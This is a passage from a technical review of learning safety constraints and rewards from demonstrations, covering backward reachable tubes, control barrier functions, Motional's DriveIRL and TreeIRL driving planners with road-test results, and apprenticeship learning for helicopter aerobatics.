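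where $\rho$ is how often each of them visits the state. If the policy spends 2% of its time in a state and the expert spends 1%, the score is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the expert never goes there, the score is infinite, which means forbidden. The expert never enters the tube and, by assumption, sometimes visits every state outside it. The forbidden states are therefore exactly the tube, after a single round of training.

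Full coverage is a strong assumption. A state the expert never visits also gets an infinite score, whether it is dangerous or just out of the way. Qadri and colleagues accept that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, though demonstrations of many tasks together cover more states than demonstrations of one.

The proof also treats failure as certain once the machine is in the tube. In traffic, failure is certain only if the other drivers act in the worst possible way. A driver who follows half a second behind another car and takes a second to react is inside the tube, because the car ahead might brake as hard as possible. It usually doesn't, so the recording looks safe. A limit learned from such recordings allows only for the disturbances that were recorded, so it can be looser than the one an engineer would calculate.

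### The simulated car

Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car that had to reach a goal without touching a circular obstacle of radius 1. The car had an agile version and a sluggish one, and both moved forward at 0.6 units a second by default. The driver could change this speed by up to 1.5 in the agile version and 0.7 in the sluggish one, and the same numbers limited how fast each could turn. A disturbance could push the car at up to 0.6 along each axis. The agile car could therefore back away from the obstacle at 0.9, slightly faster than the disturbance could push it in any direction, while the sluggish car could do so at only 0.1.

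The demonstrators were policies that knew where the obstacle was. The multi-task algorithm of Kim and others learned a limit for each car from about 200 demonstrations with varied starts and goals. Qadri and colleagues also computed the true tubes on a grid of eight million states. The tube was larger for the sluggish car, and the learned limit looked much like the tube for both cars. Qadri and colleagues attributed the remaining errors to gaps in coverage. The evidence for the match is mainly visual, because their accuracy scores, according to the caption, compare the learned limit with the obstacle itself.

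Earlier researchers thought they were recovering the failure set, perhaps because they often worked with machines like the agile car. Qadri and colleagues note that such machines are common in work on constraint learning, and a machine that can stop or turn away almost instantly has a tube barely larger than the obstacle.

### From a car to a truck, and back

A truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. If an engineer learns a limit from drivers of the car and installs it in the truck as a check on the current state alone, the check first triggers 28.6 m from the queue. Even if the truck brakes fully from there, it hits the queue at 13 m/s (47 km/h).

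A planner that simulates the truck's own motion can still use the car's limit. It rejects any plan that enters a forbidden state at a later step, and every plan that starts closer than 50 m to the queue does. The truck therefore starts braking in time, but only if the planner looks about five seconds ahead, the time the truck takes to stop. Suppose the planner looks only two seconds ahead and the truck is 45 m from the queue. After two seconds of full braking, the truck would be 13 m away at 12 m/s. The car's limit at that speed is 10.3 m, so the planner accepts the plan. But the truck needs 18 m to stop, so it hits the queue at about 6 m/s.

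Conversely, a limit learned from the truck keeps the car 50 m away at 20 m/s when 28.6 m would be enough. This is safe but needlessly cautious, and looking further ahead doesn't help.

Qadri and colleagues consider three transfers of a learned limit between machines, all with a planner that fully accounts for the new machine's dynamics. Moving a limit from a very agile machine to a less agile one does no harm, because the very agile machine's tube is the failure set. Moving a limit from a less agile machine to a more agile one makes the more agile one too cautious, as with the truck and the car. When a limit moves from a moderately agile machine to a sluggish one, they say the sluggish machine will avoid states in which it could have stayed safe.

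The braking example contradicts this last claim, since the truck ends up with exactly its own 50 m limit. The reasoning behind their lemma explains why. If the truck can do nothing that the car can't, any state that dooms the car also dooms the truck, so forbidding that state takes no safe option away from the truck. The extra caution appears when each machine can do something the other can't. A limit learned from a car with strong brakes and poor steering might stop a van with weak brakes and sharp steering from entering places where it could swerve to safety.

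A better choice of features can let the limit transfer between machines. Let $b$ be the hardest braking a machine can manage, and let the feature be the share of it needed to stop in time, $v^2/(2bd)$. The boundary is then at 1 for both the car and the truck, and the engineer only has to enter the right $b$. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning constraints on features that don't depend on the dynamics and that the new machine can match.

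Robot arms have the same problem. Two arms can move their grippers along the same path while their elbows sweep through different space, so a command that is safe for one may drive the other into an obstacle. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single safety filter that takes the positions and speeds of the robot's links as inputs. In simulations with five two-armed robots, they trained the filter on four and tested it on the fifth. The filter reduced the fifth robot's collision rate without further training, and training on four robots worked better than training on one.

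### Physical limits, habits and empty places

Real drivers seldom brake as late as they could. If every recorded driver approaching a queue at 20 m/s brakes at a comfortable 2 m/s², they all start slowing at least 100 m away, and the recordings contain no car going 20 m/s within that distance. Unless the reward accounts for comfort, a learned limit will forbid driving at 20 m/s anywhere in those 100 m. The car physically needs only the last 28.6 m to stop, so the other 71.4 m of the limit reflects drivers' habits.

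The difference between a habit and a hard limit matters when something unexpected happens. If a pedestrian steps out 60 m ahead, braking at 3.3 m/s² will stop the car. But a planner that treats the habit as a hard limit is already in a forbidden state and has no permitted plan. Engineers should therefore put habits in the reward, where the planner can weigh them against other objectives.

An engineer can separate the physical limit from the drivers' preference by measuring the machine's braking and steering on a test track and calculating the physical limit. Recording the same drivers in a second machine also helps. In the truck, the physical limit increases from 28.6 m to 50 m, but drivers who prefer to brake at 2 m/s² still start braking at 100 m.

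Qadri and colleagues propose recovering the failure set itself by learning a limit from each of several machines and forbidding only the states that all of the limits forbid. With the car and the truck, this gives the car's 28.6 m. Adding a vehicle that brakes at 10 m/s² would shrink it to 20 m. The result can never be smaller than the tube of the most capable machine, and it would still reflect any habit shared by all the drivers.

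To identify places that the demonstrators had no reason to enter, we need demonstrations of a task whose direct route passes through them. Neither a brake test nor a second machine will identify these places.

### What demonstrations can prove

An algorithm can keep every limit that fits the data, rather than choosing one, and report only what those limits have in common. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) does this for an operator whose costs and dynamics are known. It uses the lower-cost trajectories that the operator must have rejected because of the limit.

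One of their examples is a grid of 25 squares with a U-shaped forbidden region. Each square is either safe or forbidden, so there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible maps. Four demonstrations visit 17 squares and show that they are safe, leaving 256 maps. The lower-cost trajectories reduce these to three. All three forbid six of the eight unvisited squares and differ only in the other two, at least one of which is forbidden. No further demonstration could resolve this difference, because every lower-cost path through one of those two squares also goes through the other.

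Chou and colleagues also proved that demonstrations can prove a state unsafe only if it lies within $\Delta x$ of the forbidden region's edge, where $\Delta x$ is the farthest the machine can move in one time step. For a car at 20 m/s recorded ten times a second, $\Delta x$ is 2 m. A trajectory that goes deeper must first cross this outer layer, so the layer alone explains why the operator avoided that trajectory. Sometimes demonstrations cannot prove even the outer layer unsafe. If the operator takes the shortest path, for example, they cannot prove that squares along a long straight edge are forbidden, because no shorter path enters just one of them.

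The grid method can prove a square safe only if a demonstration visited it. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) goes further by assuming a form for the limit. Suppose the limit is a minimum gap of unknown size, a driver holds a gap of 20 m, and a plan that closed to 18 m would have scored better on the driver's objective. The minimum must then be more than 18 m and at most 20 m. Gaps of 20 m or more are certainly safe, gaps of 18 m or less are certainly unsafe, and the algorithm labels anything in between "unsure".

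They proved that these answers are correct if the assumed form of the forbidden region is right. If the region is a union of boxes, assuming too many boxes only produces more "unsure" answers, but assuming too few removes the guarantee. You can't tell from the data alone how many are enough, because there may be parts of the region that no demonstration came near.

In their tests, a simulated seven-jointed arm had to keep its gripper within limits on position and tilt, as it would when carrying a full cup. With seven computed demonstrations, the algorithm was right about every state it declared safe or unsafe. With five demonstrations that a person gave in virtual reality, it slightly overestimated the unsafe region. People are not perfectly efficient, so Chou and colleagues had counted a plan as unsafe only if its total on the measure being minimized was less than 90% of the person's. For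 a simulated quadcopter with a limit on its rate of rotation, two demonstrations were enough to make every answer correct. A neural network trained on the same data was less accurate in both cases, because it produces a single limit that roughly fits the data.

These guarantees are compatible with the result of Qadri and colleagues. The failure set and the tube both fit the demonstrations, so a method that keeps every explanation cannot prove that a state inside the tube but outside the failure set is unsafe. "Safe" therefore has a narrow meaning here. If the limit depends only on position, the algorithm may correctly report that a position 10 m from the queue is safe even though a car arriving there at 20 m/s will crash, so the planner has to work out whether the machine can stop.

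### Enforcing a limit

The most direct way to enforce a limit is to make it a hard constraint that the planner checks at every step of a plan. Each plan should also end in a state where the machine can remain safely, such as standing still. Otherwise, the planner can fail in the same way as the truck that planned only two seconds ahead.

The alternative is a safety filter that corrects each command just before the machine carries it out. It can do this with a *control barrier function*, a function $h(x)$ of the state that is positive or zero wherever the machine is safe. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, set out the theory for machines whose state changes as $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the command. In every state, some available command must satisfy

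$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Ames and colleagues give the theorem that a machine which starts in the safe set and always obeys this inequality never leaves it, provided that the controller is smooth enough and the gradient of $h$ doesn't vanish at the boundary. The filter picks the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the inequality. This is a small quadratic program, which a computer can solve hundreds of times a second.

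For the queue, the state is the distance $d$ and the speed $v$, with $\dot d = -v$, and the command is the braking $u$, with $\dot v = -u$. A suitable barrier is the distance that would be left after stopping as hard as possible:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}, \qquad \dot h = -v\left(1 - \frac{u}{b}\right).$$

With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the inequality becomes

$$u \ge b\left(1 - \frac{\gamma h}{v}\right).$$

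At 20 m/s and with $\gamma = 1$ per second, the filter demands at least this much braking:

| Distance to the queue | Car, $b = 7$ m/s² | Truck, $b = 4$ m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m | none | none |
| 60 m | none | 2.0 m/s² |
| 50 m | none | 4.0 m/s² |
| 40 m | 3.0 m/s² | too late |
| 28.6 m | 7.0 m/s² | too late |

A larger $\gamma$ lets the machine come closer before the filter intervenes, and then makes it brake harder. The filter uses only the present state, but it still protects the truck because $h$ already includes the stopping distance. If $b$ were set to the car's value, the filter would fail to protect the truck, as the instant check did. That value would also fail to protect the car on a wet road where braking is limited to 4 m/s².

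A sensible limit can fail as a barrier if staying within it requires more braking than is allowed. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) used the rule that a car should stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front, and limited braking to a quarter of gravity (2.45 m/s²) for comfort. But a car travelling at 22 m/s that is already 1.8 seconds behind a car travelling at 10 m/s must brake at 6.7 m/s² to keep to the rule. In simulation, the filter exceeded the comfort limits. The study then replaced the rule with a barrier that accounts for the car's limited braking and for the car in front braking as hard as it can. With this barrier, the car braked earlier and stayed within both limits, though the calculation assumes no reaction delay.

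In the same study, a barrier of the same form as the one in the queue example kept a car in its lane. With sideways acceleration limited to 0.3 times gravity, a car drifting towards the edge of its permitted range at 1 m/s must start correcting at least 0.17 m before it.

Ames and colleagues describe a general way to build such barriers when the controls are limited. The engineer chooses an emergency manoeuvre, such as full braking or a swerve, and sets $h$ to the smallest margin the machine would have during it. Full braking towards the queue gives exactly $d - v^2/2b$. For complicated machines, the engineer has to simulate the manoeuvre from each state, which becomes slow as the number of variables grows.

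A filter can also create problems for the policy it corrects by pushing the robot into states that its demonstrations hardly cover, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out. Braking along the planned path avoids this but doesn't get the robot around an obstacle that blocks the path. The study's remedy is to train the robot on demonstrations that complete the task along several paths.

### Learning the barrier from demonstrations

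Demonstrations aren't needed for a stationary queue, because the failure set is obvious and the braking distance is easy to calculate. They also aren't needed for force and speed limits that a published standard already sets. Learning is useful when people recognise the danger but can't define it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* gives tailgating as an example.

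The method relies on the result of Qadri and colleagues. A barrier requires a set of states that the machine can stay in. The states outside the tube form such a set, whereas those outside the failure set usually do not. The engineer supplies the dynamics, the demonstrations and a reference controller that does the task but ignores safety. The algorithm learns a constraint from the difference between the controller's behaviour and the expert's, and uses it to label simulated states as safe or unsafe. It then trains a neural network to be positive on the safe states and negative on the unsafe ones, and to satisfy the barrier inequality for the safe actions in its data.

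The study tested this on four simulated systems: an inverted pendulum, a point robot that can move in any direction, a car with a fixed speed, and a quadcopter that had to avoid the ground. Computer programs served as the experts and provided 150 demonstrations for the point robot, 100 for the car and 60 for the quadcopter. The table compares the learned barrier with one trained on the true safety labels, and with ROCBF, an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe. Each entry gives the collision rate, then the success rate.

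| System | Learned from demonstrations | True labels | ROCBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0%, 80.6% | 0%, 86.2% | 0%, 9.8% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2%, 99.8% | 0.6%, 99.4% | 5.0%, 95.0% |
| Car | 1.8%, 97.6% | 0.3%, 99.6% | 69.3%, 6.4% |
| Quadcopter | 17.1%, 77.2% | 1.5%, 98.0% | 75.0%, 0% |

On the first three systems, the learned barrier did nearly as well as the one with true labels. The quadcopter has six state variables, more than any of the others, and it crashed on about one run in six. Part of the reason was a shortcut that saved training time by trying a coarse grid of commands. Without the shortcut, training took about 25% longer and the collision rate fell to 9.3%, still six times the rate with true labels.

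Gaps in the demonstrations also caused errors. The point robot's demonstrations all passed close to the obstacle, so the learned constraint marked open space far from it as forbidden. Performance was highly sensitive to the cut-off between safe and unsafe scores, which the study set at 0.3 to 0.6 depending on the system. The study recommends trying several values and keeping the one that does best on validation data. This is easy when failure means hitting the ground, but to count tailgating failures, the engineer already needs the definition of tailgating that the method was supposed to supply.

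A learned barrier lacks the guarantee that Ames and colleagues prove. Their theorem requires the inequality to hold in every state, while training only encourages it in the states the algorithm sampled. The proof also does not establish that the labels were right. If the network marks a dangerous state as safe, the filter can satisfy the inequality and still let the machine crash.

The engineer still gets a fast filter and a condition that a computer can check. For any state, the computer can calculate whether an available command satisfies the inequality, so the engineer can search for states where none does and retrain the network on them. Tabbara and colleagues also mention work that uses conformal prediction, a statistical method, to bound the errors of learned filters. These bounds are probabilistic and generally require the test cases to resemble the machine's working conditions, so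 a filter tested on dry roads would need new tests before anyone relied on it in the rain.

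## Combining a learned reward with safety checks in a driving planner

Motional, an American self-driving car company, has tested two planners that use a reward learned from human drivers to choose among possible motions. Both also rely on hand-written safety rules. DriveIRL (2022) can remove unsafe motions before it scores the rest. TreeIRL (2025) uses a hand-written reward to search for good motions, then uses the learned reward to pick one. Motional also tested versions with one part missing, which gives some idea of how much each part contributes to safety.

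### Generate, filter and score

*Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes DriveIRL as the first planner to use IRL to drive a car in dense city traffic. The planner makes each decision in three steps.

First, a generator produces 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the car's route. Each has a constant acceleration, and these range from braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². If the car has drifted off the centre line of its lane, every candidate steers back to it.

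Second, an optional filter checks whether the car could still stop if it followed the candidate for one second and then braked, building up gradually to 2.5 m/s². The filter assumes that every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² in the meantime, and it rejects the candidate if the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 m. The filter is a hand-written approximation to the backward reachable tube.

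Suppose the car and the one ahead are both travelling at 15 m/s, the speed limit on the Las Vegas Strip. A candidate that holds this speed covers 15 m in the first second and then about 50 m while braking, and the car ahead stops in 32 m, so the filter accepts the candidate only if the gap is at least 35 m, or 2.3 seconds. This leaves a good margin, because even if the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², twice as hard as the filter assumes, the car behind can wait a second and still stop in time by braking at a little over 3 m/s².

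The same caution makes the car brake hard when another car cuts in 10 m ahead at the same speed, even though the gap isn't closing. Every candidate that brakes more gently than about 3.3 m/s² fails the check.

Third, a neural network scores the remaining candidates, and the car starts to follow the best one. The network uses six features:

- time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit another road user
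- the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead
- the highest jerk
- the highest sideways acceleration
- how smoothly the candidate continues the last second of driving
- speed relative to the limit

The learned reward turns each feature into a score between −1 and 1 and adds up the scores using learned weights, so an engineer can see which feature raised or lowered a candidate's total. But each feature's score also depends on the other features, so the weights don't set fixed trade-offs between features as they would in a linear reward.

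### What the scorer learned

The demonstrations were 182,032 recordings of skilled drivers in Las Vegas, each 11 seconds long, or about 556 hours in total. Phan-Minh and colleagues left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow other vehicles. In 29% of the recordings the car never moved, and in only 6% did it come within 1.7 seconds of the vehicle ahead.

For each recording, they discarded any candidates that might be unsafe and treated the one closest to the driver's actual trajectory as the driver's choice. They then fitted the network with the maximum entropy loss, multiplied by a factor that reduces the influence of easy examples:

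$$\text{loss} = -(1-P)^2 \ln P ,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the network gives to the driver's choice. If $P$ is 0.9, the loss is 0.001 instead of 0.105. If $P$ is 0.1, it is 1.87 instead of 2.30. The harder example now counts about 1,770 times as much as the easy one, up from 22 times. This improved the results for turns and close following, which are rare in the data. The drawback is that the fitted model no longer reproduces the drivers' average features, as an ordinary maximum entropy fit does, so its scores are better for ranking candidates than for predicting how often drivers would choose each one.

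Phan-Minh and colleagues tested what each feature contributed by removing one at a time and running the scorer, without the filter, on 1,000 simulated scenarios. Tailgating here means coming within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead.

| Feature removed | Collision score | Tailgating score | Comfort score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 |
| Time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 |
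| Vehicle ahead | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.817 |
| Highest jerk | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.825 |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.821 |
| Continuity with past driving | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 |
| Speed limit | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.809 |

A score of 0.001 represents one collision in 1,000 scenarios, so the differences between 0.001 and 0.005 may be due to chance. The 55 collisions that occurred when the time-to-collision feature was removed are too many to be due to chance. Most of the scorer's ability to avoid collisions therefore depended on a feature that engineers had designed to measure danger, and the demonstrations determined its weight.

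The rule for choosing training examples also affected the collision score, which rose to 0.036 when Phan-Minh and colleagues stopped discarding possibly unsafe candidates before picking the one closest to what the driver did. So some of the caution the network learned came from this rule rather than from the drivers.

On a separate test of 3,000 scenarios, the collision score was 0.003 for the scorer alone, 0.001 with the filter and 0.005 for a standard car-following formula. That is roughly nine, three and fifteen collisions, and the difference between nine and fifteen could easily be chance. The scorer had a clearer advantage over the formula in driving like a person, since its trajectories were about half as far from the human ones by the study's measure.

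### Searching for better candidates

DriveIRL's fixed list of accelerations is simple, but most of its candidates brake or accelerate too much for any given situation, so there may be no comfortable candidate left after the filter removes the unsafe ones. *TreeIRL* replaces the list with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences and mostly explores the promising branches.

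Every half second along a planned trajectory, the car can choose one of five values of jerk, from −2 to 2 m/s³. Over eight seconds that makes 16 choices and about 150 billion possible sequences. The planner explores them in only 400 rounds, each with four steps:

1. Starting from the present state, follow the tree, favouring actions that have earned a high reward or that the search has seldom tried.
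2. On reaching an untried action, add the state it leads to.
3. Simulate the remaining time using a standard car-following formula, and add up the reward.
4. Update the average reward of every action along the path.

The planner then follows the most-visited branches to collect 100 candidates, and the learned scorer picks one. The search takes about 10 milliseconds. Replacing the formula in the third step with a neural network increased the time to more than half a second, which is too slow for a planner that has to run ten times a second.

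Motional's engineers wrote the reward for this search by hand. At each half-second step, the cost includes 0.05 times the jerk squared, 0.2 times the acceleration squared and 0.1 times the difference from the speed limit. A collision adds 10 times the squared speed difference between the two vehicles. Coming within 2 m of the vehicle ahead also adds a penalty.

This reward passes the crash-or-park test for any serious collision. Without discounting, the penalty for standing still for eight seconds on an empty road with a limit of 15 m/s is 24, while the penalty for hitting a car moving 5 m/s slower is at least 250. But the reward penalises collisions without forbidding them. TreeIRL also lacks DriveIRL's filter, so the scorer can select one of the riskier candidates found by the search. The search also keeps each nearby vehicle on its most likely predicted path, whatever the self-driving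 car does.

Motional trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of expert driving, using much the same method as DriveIRL. The main change was to give the first few seconds the most weight when matching candidates to the human trajectory, because later in the trajectory the driver may be reacting to something nobody could have foreseen, such as a traffic light turning green.

### Results on hard cut-ins

Motional first compared the planners in 7,051 simulated scenarios from Las Vegas. Tree search alone, both versions of DriveIRL and TreeIRL all had a collision rate of about 0.01. The engineers then looked at 134 scenarios in which another car cuts in abruptly at short range, counting only collisions that the self-driving car could have avoided by slowing down.

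| Planner | Collision rate | Comfort score |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search alone | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| DriveIRL | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| DriveIRL with filter | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| TreeIRL | 0.19 | 0.87 |

The filter halved DriveIRL's collisions, but its assumptions led to harsh braking. TreeIRL and DriveIRL with the filter differed by only about four collisions, too few to say that either is safer. TreeIRL's advantage is that it avoided nearly as many collisions without the loss of comfort. Both still crashed in more than 15% of these scenarios, although the other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react.

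### Results on the road in Las Vegas

Motional then drove all four planners on public roads in Las Vegas, with a safety driver ready to take over. *TreeIRL* reports the results as miles per event, and the numbers of takeovers in this table are calculated from those figures.

| | Tree search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven autonomously | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
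| Miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| Safety takeovers | 15 | 45 | 13 | 15 |
| … for the car ahead | 2 | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| … for cut-ins | 0 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| … for traffic lights | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| … for other reasons | 7 | 0 | 3 | 11 |

Safety takeovers were about twelve times less frequent with TreeIRL than with DriveIRL. *TreeIRL* describes the improvement in safety as about two orders of magnitude, which is true of failures to respond to the car ahead. These happened every 2.57 miles with DriveIRL and not at all in 268 miles with TreeIRL. TreeIRL also had no failures on cut-ins, but 11 of its 15 takeovers had none of the three listed causes. The 268-mile test is also far too short to show that cut-in and car-following failures are rare.

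The planner controls only the car's speed along the centre of its lane, and other software corrects the steering, so the test provides no evidence about lane changes, overtaking or swerving round an obstacle. According to *TreeIRL*, adding steering would probably take far too many rounds of search unless a better learned policy guided the search.

Takeovers also depend on the safety driver's judgement. Motional's engineers re-simulated the takeovers and found that a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. In 717 detailed simulations of difficult scenes, the rate of front collisions was 0.05 for DriveIRL and 0.03 for TreeIRL, a much smaller difference than on the road. The engineers concluded that early road tests are essential because simulation can miss large differences between planners. They also acknowledged that part of the gap on the road comes from how safe each planner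 felt to the safety driver.

The test team's judgments of comfort also differed from the measurements. The team reported jerky driving every 2.8 miles with tree search alone and every 13.4 miles with TreeIRL. But in the logs, sharp brake taps occurred every 1.08 miles with tree search alone and every 1.11 miles with TreeIRL.

The planners also did not all use the same software to smooth their trajectories. Motional paired each planner with whichever of two programs suited it better. In tests with DriveIRL, the program used for both DriveIRL versions took 73 milliseconds on average, while the program used for the tree-search planners took 15. Pairing them this way is fair for comparing complete systems, but some of the difference between DriveIRL and TreeIRL may come from the smoothing software rather than from how they choose trajectories.

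For comparison, *EponaX* (2026) reports 12 safety-related interventions in about 240 km of driving in Shanghai, or one every 20 km (12 miles), for a driving model that does not use a learned reward. Some were for turning too wide, which Motional's test was not designed to examine. The two tests used different roads and safety drivers, so it is impossible to say which system is safer.

### How much of the safety was learned

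Tree search alone and TreeIRL use the same search and smoothing program, so comparing them is the best way to isolate the effect of the learned reward. Adding the scorer lowered the collision rate in the hard cut-ins from 0.31 to 0.19, or about 16 fewer collisions. On the road, each planner had 15 takeovers, but TreeIRL drove more than twice as far. If the two were equally safe and takeovers were independent, a result this favourable to TreeIRL would occur about 2% of the time.

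The learned reward probably made the car safer, at least as judged by the safety drivers. Motional's engineers found that the search and the scorer each improved both safety and comfort, though they had expected safety to come from the search and comfort from the scorer. The evidence is weaker for the dangers the engineers emphasise most. Tree search alone had two takeovers because of the car ahead and none because of cut-ins, while TreeIRL had none for either. With so few events, chance could explain the difference.

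The hand-written parts made a larger difference. Of the four planners, DriveIRL without its filter relied most heavily on the learned reward and performed worst, with 45 takeovers in 64 miles. The filter reduced its takeover rate by nearly four fifths. Even the scorer's contribution isn't purely learned from people, since when Motional matched candidates to the human driving, it excluded those that would have hit another vehicle.

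Two further tests would give a clearer answer. One would replace the learned scorer with a simple hand-written rule, such as choosing the smoothest candidate, out of the 100, that keeps a two-second gap. If the rule worked equally well, the 1,360 hours of human driving would have added little. The other would apply DriveIRL's filter to TreeIRL's candidates, to see whether the scorer still chooses trajectories that fail a basic check. The filter should cause fewer problems there than in DriveIRL, because TreeIRL's search supplies many more candidates suited to the situation.

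### A reward fitted to a simulator's scores

In *IRL-VLA*, Jiang, Heng and colleagues (2025) use a vision-language-action model as the policy. This is a neural network that takes in camera images and a driving command and produces a trajectory. They first trained the policy to imitate human driving, then fitted a reward model, and finally trained the policy by reinforcement learning on that reward.

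They call the second stage inverse reinforcement learning, but it doesn't infer what human drivers wanted. The reward model learns to predict eight scores that the NAVSIM driving simulator calculates by fixed rules, including scores for collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. Training minimises

$$\sum_{i,m} w_m\,\big|\hat r^{\,i}_m - r^{\,i}_m\big| ,$$

where $r^{\,i}_m$ is the simulator's score for trajectory $i$ on measure $m$, $\hat r^{\,i}_m$ is the model's prediction, and the weights $w_m$ come from the benchmark's own definition. Some of the trajectories come from human driving, but the simulator decides how good they are. If the simulator's designers had given comfort too much weight, the reward model would faithfully reproduce the mistake.

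The reward model is still useful because it can score a trajectory much faster than a simulator that has to render camera images. An engineer who uses it should check it as they would any hand-written reward, and also check how closely it matches the simulator on the trajectories the policy later produces.

Reinforcement learning on this reward raised the policy's progress score from 83.9 to 96.2 out of 100. Its no-collision score fell from 98.3 to 96.9, so the shortfall from a perfect score nearly doubled. The overall score rose only from 74.4 to 74.9. Jiang and colleagues also had to keep an imitation term in the objective, and giving it too little or too much weight left the overall score below its starting value. They tested the policy only on the benchmark, and few engineers would accept this increase in collisions for the extra progress in a real car.

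### Learned scoring in 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, note that many current driving models propose a pool of trajectories and use a scorer to select one, which lets engineers retrain the scorer without changing the rest of the model. They add that a good planner proposes mostly safe trajectories, so the scorer has few examples from which to learn where safe driving ends. To provide more, they shift recorded human trajectories sideways towards the edge of the road, or forwards towards the car ahead, and train the scorer on the results.

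Many rewards in recent work are hand-written, though. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) describes several planners that developers tuned on benchmark scores. One of them, Qwen-Drive, gives progress a weight of 6, time to collision 4 and comfort 2, and adds a reward for staying close to the recorded human trajectory.

Scoring a planned trajectory also leaves out what happens when the car tries to follow it. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026), reinforcement learning with a reward for the planned trajectory gave the best score on a test that compared plans with recordings, but the planner succeeded in only 78.1% of cases when it had to drive in simulation. A reward based on the outcome of executing the plan raised this to 94.4%. DriveIRL and TreeIRL also score planned trajectories, which is one reason their results in closed-loop simulation and on the road matter more than how well they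 match recorded driving.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) brings learned scoring closer to production cars. It uses 11,162 recordings of drivers taking over from a model that was already running on such cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers often take over too late or when nothing is wrong, so copying what they did would be a mistake. More than a third of the takeovers concerned navigation, such as a missed turn.

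Ren and colleagues instead trained a scorer to give a high score to the candidate trajectory closest to what happened in normal driving, and to lower the score of a recorded trajectory if a takeover followed within six seconds. The candidates include the model's own plans, random variations of them, and the driver's correction shifted earlier by up to 2.5 seconds. If a candidate clearly outscores the recorded trajectory in the six seconds before a takeover, it becomes the new training example for the driving model.

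In 587 difficult scenes reconstructed from real recordings, the original model succeeded 70.9% of the time. Training it to copy the recorded driving raised this to 75.3%, and training it on the revised examples raised it to 81.6%. Training it with the scorer directly as the reward reached only 77.3%. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model began to produce trajectories unlike those the scorer had trained on, a problem Huang and colleagues had warned about with their own learned rewards. A planner that picks from a limited set of candidates has fewer chances to exploit a scorer's mistakes.

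The scorer runs only during training, not in the car. Ren and colleagues tested the updated model only in simulation, where the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. The model still failed in about half of the scenes where it had to get round an obstacle while facing oncoming traffic.

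## Learning from operators of aircraft, off-road vehicles and robot arms

Researchers have also used demonstrations to fly model helicopters through aerobatics, steer a vehicle across rough terrain and predict how people move their arms. They still set a good deal by hand in each project, often because it was not safe to try whatever an algorithm proposed on a real machine.

### Flips, rolls and funnels

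Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, had a computer fly a 6 kg radio-controlled helicopter through flips, rolls and funnels. A funnel is a fast circle flown sideways, with the nose or tail pointing at the centre. A human pilot's flights provided data for a dynamics model and a standard for judging the computer's flying.

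The reward had 24 features, which penalised errors in the helicopter's motion, the size of the control inputs, sudden changes in those inputs, and errors that built up over time. To set the weights, Abbeel and colleagues used the algorithm that Abbeel and Ng had used for their simulated car. But the weights it generated along the way often produced policies that were unsafe to fly. The algorithm's guarantee covers only the policies it ends with, so an earlier policy that would be harmless in a simulator could destroy a real helicopter.

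They therefore kept the idea behind the algorithm but adjusted the weights by hand, comparing the computer's flying with the pilot's and changing the weights on the features that differed most. For the flip, they spent about an hour finding weights that let the helicopter flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter then oscillated, which it never did when the pilot flew it, so they raised the penalty on sudden control changes.

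The finished controller flew twelve circuits of a tail-in funnel, 5 m in radius, at 5.3 m/s, with a typical position error of 1.5 m. According to Abbeel and colleagues, expert pilots can keep up that accuracy for one or two circuits at most.

### Several imperfect flights, one intended flight

For harder manoeuvres, Abbeel, Coates and Ng inferred the trajectory the pilot was trying to fly (*Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, 2010). They distinguish this from IRL, which infers a reward. The controller's reward still depends on the inferred trajectory, because it includes a penalty for straying from it, but the engineers chose the form and size of that penalty.

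The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the researchers kept the best five or so flights. Averaging these flights moment by moment would not work because their timing differs. During a flip, for example, the pilot reverses the rotor's thrust once the helicopter is upside down. If the reversal comes at 1.0 seconds in one flight and 1.3 seconds in another, the averaged controls give almost no thrust between those times, and the helicopter drops.

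Instead, they treated each flight as a distorted recording of one hidden, intended flight:

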